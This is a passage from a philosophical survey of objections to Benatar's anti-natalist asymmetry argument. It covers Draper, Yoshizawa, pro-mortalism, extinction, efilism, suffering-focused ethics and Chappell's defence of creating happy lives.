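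Nebel recognises that his account seems to lead to Benatar's conclusion, because even a happy life contains some frustrations and so is worse than never existing in some respects and better in none. He replies that an option can be better in one respect and no worse in any other without being better overall. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and *y* is incommensurate with both 1 and 2.

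| | First respect | Second respect | Third respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 1 | 2 | *y* |
| **Option 2** | 2 | *y* | 1 |
| **Option 3** | *y* | 1 | 2 |

Option 2 is better than Option 1 in the first respect and no worse in the others. Likewise, Option 3 is better than Option 2 in the third respect, and Option 1 is better than Option 3 in the second. If the rule were correct, Option 1 would be worse than Option 2, which would be worse than Option 3, which would be worse than Option 1. Brown's example of three worlds has the same structure, with never existing in place of *y*.

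Benatar could avoid this circle by restricting the rule to comparisons with never existing, because all the goods of a life are then absent together. But the Davina case is also a counterexample to the restricted rule, so it is the greater threat to his argument.

### Draper and the two ways of ranking

Draper accepts Benatar's four claims and traces them to a difference between two kinds of value. Pain is bad unconditionally, whereas pleasure is good only if its subject exists at some time. The standards for comparing outcomes therefore depend on which outcome occurs. If a person exists, both their pleasures and their pains count, but if they never exist, only the pains they would have had count.

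Draper gives no figures, but suppose, for example, that a happy life for Jane would contain 100 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and a miserable one 10 of pleasure and 100 of pain.

| | By the standards that apply if Jane exists | By the standards that apply if Jane never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Happy life** | 90 | −10 |
| **Miserable life** | −90 | −100 |
| **Never existing** | 0 | 0 |

Draper considers two ways to rank outcomes when the standards differ. The *shared-standards-only* approach counts only what matters by both sets of standards. Only pain does, so never existing is better than the happy life, which is Benatar's result. The *all-standards-are-equal* approach ranks the outcomes by each set separately and gives an overall ranking only if the two rankings match. They differ for the happy life, so it and never existing are incomparable (Draper's word for incommensurate). Both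 rankings place the miserable life below never existing.

On Draper's approach, Jane's pain is a reason to prefer that she never exist. If her life is happy, the pleasure in it undercuts that reason without giving us a reason to prefer that she exist. The approach therefore explains why we should not create miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones, and Draper argues that it explains Benatar's other three judgements equally well.

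Draper prefers the second approach because the first conflicts with common sense. If the good in someone's life far outweighs the bad, Draper says, it would not be better for that person never to have existed. Benatar could object that this begs the question, since it denies his conclusion. But Draper uses the judgement only to choose between two methods that are otherwise equally plausible, and Benatar relies on common judgements too. It would not help Benatar to reply that people overrate their lives, because the judgement is only about what follows if the good far outweighs the bad.

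Draper's approach also avoids an intransitive ranking, which supports it independently of common sense about Benatar's conclusion. On the shared-standards-only approach, D is as good as E and better than F, while F is better than E. This is the intransitive ranking that caused trouble in the Davina case. On Draper's approach, the lives E and F are both incomparable with D, and F is better than E, which is consistent. Benatar needs the shared-standards-only approach, but the four judgements do not favour it, since Draper's approach also explains them.

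Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, makes the related objection that Benatar judges pain by the standards of someone who exists, but pleasure on the assumption that no such person exists. If this were allowed, we could also judge pleasure by the standards of someone who exists, and pain on the assumption that no such person does. Pleasure would then be better than its absence, and pain no worse than its absence, so every life with any good in it would be a benefit, however terrible the rest. Piller concludes that both arguments are invalid. Benatar could block the reversed argument by replying that pain counts by either standard. But Draper grants him that, and Benatar's conclusion still does not follow.

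Draper's view has a drawback when we choose between creating two different people. Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who could wait some years and have a different child, to whom she could give a better start. Most people think she should wait. For Draper, the two outcomes are incomparable in terms of personal value, so the reason to wait has to be that the happier child would make the world better. Draper admits that this reason may not be enough to make it wrong for the girl to have a child now.

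Lohmar objects to asymmetric accounts in general, arguing that how two outcomes compare for a person should depend on their intrinsic value. Draper can reply that the comparison does depend on intrinsic value, because the intrinsic value of pleasure is itself conditional. This reply will not satisfy a critic who finds conditional intrinsic value mysterious, and Draper agrees that the underlying asymmetry is very puzzling.

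### Parts of lives and whole lives

Yoshizawa raises a different problem. Benatar applies the asymmetry to parts of lives, such as pains and pleasures, to explain the four judgements about whole lives, such as whether we have a duty to create a happy or a miserable person. But he doesn't say how to get from the parts to the whole. Yoshizawa argues that there are two ways to do it, and that neither helps Benatar. A life with ten goods and one harm, all of about the same size, can serve as an example.

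One way to apply the asymmetry to a life with ten goods and one harm is to compare each part with its absence before judging the whole. None of the goods is an advantage over its absence, but the harm is a disadvantage, so the life is worse than never existing, as Benatar concludes. The same is true of any life with some harm in it, so by this method we should avoid creating happy people as well as miserable ones. Yoshizawa argues that the asymmetry, applied this way, fails to explain the common judgement, which treats the two cases differently.

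One response is to evaluate the whole life before applying the asymmetry. A life with ten goods and one harm is good. By Benatar's fourth claim, the absence of something good is not bad if nobody is deprived of it, so we have no duty to create this life. We have no duty to avoid creating it either, since it is not bad. A life with one good and ten harms is bad and its absence is good, so we should not create it. This approach explains all four judgements without implying that coming into existence is always a harm.

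Yoshizawa's objection to the first method seems to need a further assumption. Benatar's first judgement is only that we have no duty to create happy people. That holds even if creating them is wrong, since we have no duty to do what is wrong. To get a conflict, we have to add that creating happy people is permissible, as Piller does in his version of the asymmetry of procreational duties. Benatar can object that this assumes anti-natalism is false.

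Yoshizawa anticipates the charge and distinguishes the beliefs to be explained from the conclusions of the theory that explains them. Most people would find it strange to give a child's happiness as a reason against having the child, and an explanation of what people believe should fit this belief too. That is reasonable, since Benatar's argument also starts from what most people believe. But a good theory can give us reason to revise some of our beliefs while explaining others, so the conflict weakens the support for the asymmetry without removing it.

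The second method is more damaging because it needs no such assumption. Benatar can't easily deny that the asymmetry applies to whole lives, since he told Spurrett that a valuable life is an example of a benefit. He could consistently apply it to individual pains and pleasures as well, because if the absence of a happy life is no worse than its presence, it may still be better. But if applying the asymmetry to whole lives is enough to explain the four judgements, they give us no reason to apply it to each pain and pleasure separately, as Benatar's argument requires.

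Tim Bayne proposed in 2010 that the judgement about duties rests on an asymmetry between good and bad lives. Benatar replied that this merely restates the judgement and that his own explanation is more fundamental. Yoshizawa answers that a claim about value can explain a claim about duty, and that the whole-life explanation also uses Benatar's asymmetry, but at a different stage. Benatar also suggested to Yoshizawa that ordinary people think imprecisely about procreation, so an explanation of their beliefs might be acceptable even if it has a gap. Yoshizawa replies that such an explanation is not acceptable when another is at least as good and has no gap. *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* defends Benatar but criticises his attempt to support the asymmetry as the best explanation of other moral judgements.

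The order also matters for critics who explain the judgements by appeal to duties or reasons. Suppose we have a duty to avoid causing harm but no duty to provide benefits. If we apply this rule to the parts of a life, the single harm makes it wrong to create the life with ten goods, but if we apply it to whole lives, we may create that life and may not create a miserable one. Yoshizawa warns that Harman's explanation in terms of stronger and weaker reasons could lead to a form of anti-natalism unless she evaluates whole lives first. Christopher Belshaw argues that the reasons behind the common view about creating people do lead to anti-natalism. McMahan disagrees in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024).

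## How the argument has been applied to death, extinction and large-scale suffering

Benatar denies that his argument leads to pro-mortalism, the view that it is better for people who already exist to die than to go on living. Pro-mortalism might seem to follow if coming into existence is always a harm.

### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar objects to the phrase "a life worth living" because it can mean either a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and he thinks the standards differ. In his example, being born without a limb would make a life not worth starting, but not worth ending either. People who exist have an interest in continuing to exist that can usually outweigh a good deal of harm, whereas people who never exist have no such interest to set against the harms of life. Bayne (2010) calls philosophers who separate the two standards dual-benchmark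 theorists.

The basic asymmetry also gives a different result once someone exists. Absent pleasure is bad if it deprives somebody, and Benatar thinks death deprives the person who was alive and would have had the pleasure. In 2012 Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett objected that he cannot say this unless he refutes the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who held that death does not harm the person who dies. Benatar replied that pro-mortalism would then follow only if his view were combined with Epicurus's, and few people accept Epicurus's view. He added that if death harms nobody, then killing people does not harm them, which is a problem for everyone, and pro-mortalism is no longer alarming. This is a good answer to critics who want to discredit anti-natalism by its consequences, but anyone who accepts both views may still have to accept pro-mortalism.

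Belshaw, an anti-natalist, argued for the same point without relying on Epicurus. He claimed that if the pain in a life is a reason not to start it, future pain is also a reason to end it, and almost everyone has some pain ahead. Benatar rejects the first step, but he could accept it, because the interest in living can outweigh a reason to die.

Benatar also points out that coming into existence can be a serious harm even if life is not bad now. For example, someone who will die in agony at eighty may have no reason to die at forty. We can also judge all lives against perfection, as a teacher marks all essays out of 100, but require a much higher mark for a life to be worth starting than for it to be worth continuing. Benatar thinks suicide is rational and justified more often than most people believe, but he does not think it is preferable for most people most of the time. He also counts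 the grief of those left behind as a reason against it.

### Leak on deprivation and annihilation

Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, discusses the dispute as the "suicide objection" to anti-natalism, and Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, calls pro-mortalism a natural endpoint of both of Benatar's arguments. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Epicurus. Leak grants that death can be bad both by depriving people of good things and by annihilating them, as Benatar says, but argues that it is still good for most people, if not for everyone. This is a claim about value, and Leak does not say that anyone ought to commit suicide.

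We can tell whether death deprives someone overall by comparing it with the rest of the life they would have had. If death counts as zero, it is bad for someone whose remaining years would be worth 100 and good for someone whose remaining years would be worth −100. Benatar's quality-of-life argument is that even the best lives are very poor, and Leak concludes from this that most people's remaining years fall below zero. Death may be worse for people in their prime than for the old, but it does not follow that death is bad for them overall.

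Benatar has a partial answer, because he accepts that thinking well of one's life can make it better. If someone's remaining years would be worth −20 and a cheerful outlook added 30, those years would be worth 10, and death would be bad. But Benatar allows this only for lives just below the level at which they are worth continuing. Leak argues that if life is as bad as Benatar says, few people are that close to this level, and those whom optimism lifts above it would lose only a little by dying.

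The step from "very poor" to "below zero" is questionable, because a life can fall far short of perfection and still contain more good than bad. Benatar can set the standard for a life worth continuing as low as he likes, but the better he allows our remaining years to be, the weaker his case that creating people does them serious harm. Leak's argument therefore challenges the quality-of-life argument more than the asymmetry. The asymmetry alone implies that a person with ninety blissful years and one pinprick was harmed by coming into existence, even though that person would lose a great deal by dying.

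In *The Human Predicament* (2017), Benatar also suggests that death is bad partly because it annihilates us, permanently ending our conscious experience, memories and attachments. This could make death bad even for someone with nothing good to look forward to. He compares such a death to destroying a great painting that is damaged beyond repair. Destroying it may be best, but we still regret it. Leak replies that we can regret the loss and still think death was better overall. Benatar also points out that we mourn people whose deaths ended terrible suffering, but Leak notes that we may be mourning our own loss.

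The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a case that gives annihilation more weight. Limbo Man can live out his life as normal, or spend a long time in a coma partway through and then live the rest. Everything he cares about waits for him, so he gets the same goods either way, but with the coma his life ends later. If he chooses the coma just to put off the end, he must see something bad in death besides the loss of good things. Leak thinks this choice may only reflect fear. In Kamm's variation, refusing the coma brings slightly more good things, and the sensible choice is to refuse. Postponing annihilation therefore seems to be worth less than a small amount of good.

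This variation matters because everybody dies eventually, so living on can only postpone annihilation. If postponement is worth so little, it cannot make up for years that are bad overall. Benatar might answer that a longer conscious life is worth more than a longer coma, but he would need to explain why, if the extra conscious years contain more bad than good.

### Extinction

If everyone followed Benatar's advice and had no children, humanity would die out. Benatar accepts this in *Better Never to Have Been* and argues that extinction would be better if it came about because no new people were born. He thinks earlier extinction is preferable to later, since each further generation brings more people who suffer. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that the asymmetry does not favour extinction if adding happy people is incommensurate with not adding them.

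Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls a view "pro-extinctionist" if it holds that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold such views still think a catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible, because it would cause suffering and cut lives short. Torres cites the Gaia Liberation Front, which wants humanity exterminated for the sake of the environment, as a rare exception. Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people die without being replaced, from a "killing-extinction", and accepts only a dying-extinction.

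Even a dying-extinction could be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with no younger people to support them. Benatar therefore suggests that creating some new people might be justified so that the population shrinks in stages, which he calls phased extinction. His position is thus less absolute than "it is always wrong to have children", because he allows that sparing existing people great misery might justify harming some new ones.

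Torres also attributes to Benatar the view that a world without people would be positively good. Torres contrasts this with the view of Simon Knutsson, a suffering-focused philosopher who considers an empty world the best possible but would not call it good. Benatar's four claims support at most the conclusion that an empty world would be better than ours, because he uses "good" in a relative sense when he applies it to absent pain.

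Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, grew out of the YouTube videos of a man who calls himself Inmendham. Efilists want all sentient life to end, including wild animals, and often imagine a red button that would bring this about. Benatar also thinks it would be better if other sentient species died out, so he differs from efilists mainly over the means. He regards killing as a harm to beings who have an interest in living, and he thinks that, given humans' record, it is hubris to trust them to relieve the world of suffering.

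The bioethicist Matti Häyry tested this difference with a thought experiment about a guinea pig called Marzipan. You are the last human, and you are dying. Marzipan, the last guinea pig, is healthy, but without your care her life would be quite miserable, and you could end it painlessly before you die. Häyry expected Benatar to approve of killing her. Benatar said that this would be right if she were already suffering unspeakably, but that the case is harder if she would live normally for a significant time first. This is consistent with his view that she has an interest in continuing to live. But if the rest of her life would be miserable overall, death would not deprive her of anything on balance, and Benatar's reluctance is as hard to defend as his denial of pro-mortalism.

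Whether anti-natalism applies to wild animals depends on how it is defined. Benatar says that wild animals do nothing wrong by reproducing, since they are not moral agents. But if anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, it would be better if they did not reproduce, and we might have some reason to prevent it. Whether to act on that reason has been a bigger question for people whose main concern is suffering.

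### Making people happy, not happy people

Many of these people belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. Lukas Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) begins with an intuition he calls "making people happy, not happy people". The phrase comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

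Gloor illustrates the intuition with two planets. One has 1,000 miserable inhabitants whom you could make happy, and the other is empty but could be filled with 1,000,000 happy beings. Many people would go to the miserable planet first. We treat new suffering differently, since most people would rather let 1,000 happy beings become miserable than keep them happy by creating 1,000,000 miserable ones.

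This resembles Benatar's view that absent pleasure is not bad if it deprives nobody, but Gloor mentions Benatar only as an example of someone whose view incorporates the intuition. Gloor builds on Narveson and on Christoph Fehige, who argued that we should satisfy the preferences people have but need not create new preferences to satisfy them. The intuition does not lead to anti-natalism by itself. As with Yoshizawa's objection to Benatar, much depends on whether we apply it to whole lives or to each pleasure and pain. If we apply it to whole lives, we can be neutral about creating a happy person whose life contains some pain.

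Gloor also appeals to the intuition that nothing can make up for extreme suffering. He asks whether you would rather die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Someone who refuses the torture can still think that ninety years of bliss make up for a pinprick. Suffering-focused ethics only has to give suffering priority, and most of its forms leave room for other values. Benatar's asymmetry, by contrast, implies that the smallest harm outweighs any amount of happiness when we ask whether a life was worth starting.

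Another of Gloor's arguments comes closer to Benatar's conclusion. It starts from the Buddhist and Epicurean idea that happiness is the absence of suffering. Gloor imagines 1,000 monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. You could release a gas that would give them intense pleasure until then, but this does not seem important. If pleasure has no value beyond relieving discontent, nothing in even the blissful life with a pinprick can outweigh the pinprick. Benatar reaches the same conclusion about that life, but he would presumably count the gas as a benefit to the monks, since they already exist.

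### Vinding and the long-run future

Magnus Vinding, another suffering-focused writer, rejects the view that negative utilitarians, who aim to minimise suffering, should hope for human extinction. *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (Vinding, 2015), an essay addressed to them, argued that humanity must engage with the world to reduce future suffering rather than opt out of it.

Vinding does not think that an empty world would be a tragedy. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he says he once believed it would be, because he thought death was bad for leaving less happy life in the world, and failing to create a happy person does the same. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and failing to create someone involves neither. He therefore objects to aiming for extinction on the practical ground that wild animals would go on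 suffering with no humans left to help them.

In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Vinding (2021) also asks whether persuading people not to have children is a good way to reduce suffering. He uses Gregory Lewis's idea of "suspicious convergence". Lewis imagined an opera lover claiming that donating to the opera was the best way both to promote the arts and to improve human welfare. It would be a remarkable coincidence if one activity were best for two such different aims. Vinding thinks we should be equally suspicious of the claim that campaigning against human births is the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings.

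The effects on animals are one reason to doubt that having fewer children reduces suffering. Benatar counts the suffering of animals whose habitats people destroy, but Vinding objects that he ignores the animals who are never born because their habitat has gone. Many wild animals suffer and die young, so adding a person might prevent more suffering than it causes. Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild-animal suffering, finds it plausible that encouraging people to have fewer children increases suffering overall. Vinding is more cautious and says these considerations are not a complete analysis. For example, people also add to suffering by eating farmed animals.

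Benatar cannot easily dismiss the point, because his asymmetry applies to any sentient being, so on his argument coming into existence harms each additional wild animal too. He can reply that the duty not to procreate is owed to the child, whatever happens to animals. That would preserve his moral claim, but not the claim that spreading anti-natalism reduces suffering. Vinding suggests that anti-natalists might do more good by arguing against the creation of wild animals, since suffering and early death are so common in nature.

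The other reason for doubt concerns the distant future. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a vastly larger scale than any so far. Humans could cause such suffering by, for example, spreading wildlife full of suffering beyond Earth. Even a small chance of this could matter more than anything else. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future will contain a thousand times as much suffering as we would otherwise expect. That chance contributes ten times the suffering of the ordinary future to the expected total. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why people concerned with s-risks pay less attention to individual births than to decisions that could lead to the worst futures.

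Even if extinction would stop humans from causing an s-risk, a campaign against having children will not persuade everyone, and the people it fails to persuade will still shape the future. Vinding thinks it is more effective to work directly on preventing the worst outcomes, and that a future with comparatively little suffering should get less of our attention. He also recommends cooperating with people who have other values, because conflict is one of the main ways the worst outcomes could come about. Trying to bring about extinction against other people's wishes would invite such conflict.

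### Chappell's defence of happy lives

Other effective altruists think that creating happy people is good in itself. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues against the view that we have strong moral reason to prevent miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. He agrees that nobody has a duty to have children, but he thinks this is because such a duty would demand too much. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney. We have no duty to give everything we own to the poor, yet helping them is still good, and Chappell thinks the same is true of creating happy people.

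Benatar denies that we would have a duty to create happy people even if it required no sacrifice, and Chappell describes a case in which it requires almost none. A colony of happy people will come into existence in a distant, otherwise inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you have good reason to leave the apple alone and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. If most people agree, Benatar can no longer rely on the first of the four judgements that support his asymmetry. If they see no reason to leave the apple alone, he can still rely on that judgement, and Chappell's explanation of it fails.

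Chappell also has an answer to cases like Gloor's two planets. He asks us to choose between greatly helping Ann, whose quality of life is close to zero, and creating a new person, Ben, who would be happy. We should help Ann, but perhaps only because she is badly off. Chappell finds it less clear that we should make Annabelle, who already has an excellent life, even happier instead of creating Ben. Similarly, we may go to the miserable planet first because its inhabitants need help, and still think that filling the empty planet would be good.

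*Against Anti-natalism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that calls life a "gift", criticises Benatar directly. It argues that everyone agrees it is bad to create a miserable life, even though someone who never exists is not better off for having avoided one. By the same reasoning, creating a happy life is good, even though nobody is worse off if we don't. The post also argues that anti-natalists treat harms as all that matters, and parodies them with the opposite argument, that we have no reason to avoid creating miserable people because nobody would exist to enjoy the relief.

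The accusation is unfair to Benatar, who thinks that pleasures matter a great deal to people who exist. The parody is more effective, because it shows that "nobody is deprived" cannot justify the asymmetry without a further reason for treating pain differently. Benatar's reason is that the asymmetry explains the four judgements, so the post refutes him only if those judgements have a better explanation.

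In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, Vinding suggests that happy lives seem worth creating because we imagine the good they would do for others. If we picture each person alone in a simulated world, with no effect on anyone else, creating them may seem much less valuable. These imagined benefits could explain part of our reaction to the distant realm, whose inhabitants cannot affect us but can presumably love and help one another.

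Vinding asks whether the people in the realm suffer. If they never do, we can learn little from the case about real children. If they suffer losses, failures and death as we do, he thinks one could argue for eating the apple, because it would prevent all of this and nobody would miss the colony. He also argues that even if happy lives are worth creating, we might never be justified in using resources to create them when those resources could prevent extreme suffering. This claim is more modest than Benatar's, and Chappell's case does not count against it, since leaving an apple alone diverts no resources from anyone who suffers.

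Chappell has also warned against "valorizing the void", or treating an empty world as an ideal, and thinks that any adequate moral theory must rank a utopia above it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* replies that many suffering-focused views do rank a utopia higher, provided that it is free of extreme suffering. Only views that recognise no positive goods are indifferent between an empty world and a utopia without any suffering. The reply adds that total utilitarianism, which Chappell finds attractive, would approve of adding people in torment to an empty world if enough people with lives barely worth living were added too. This is a difficulty for Chappell's side, but it does not make indifference to a utopia any easier to accept.

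The two sides also disagree about what to do while the question is open. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, argues that depopulation is bad. A commenter on *Against Anti-natalism* proposed keeping the population at the minimum needed to avoid extinction and make progress in philosophy, so that later generations could choose between natalism and anti-natalism. Someone replied that a large population also leaves that choice open, and that aiming for the minimum risks undershooting it. The first commenter then said that the more important question was whether to restrict the settlement of space, because once colonies had spread widely, some might keep creating bad lives and nobody else could stop them.
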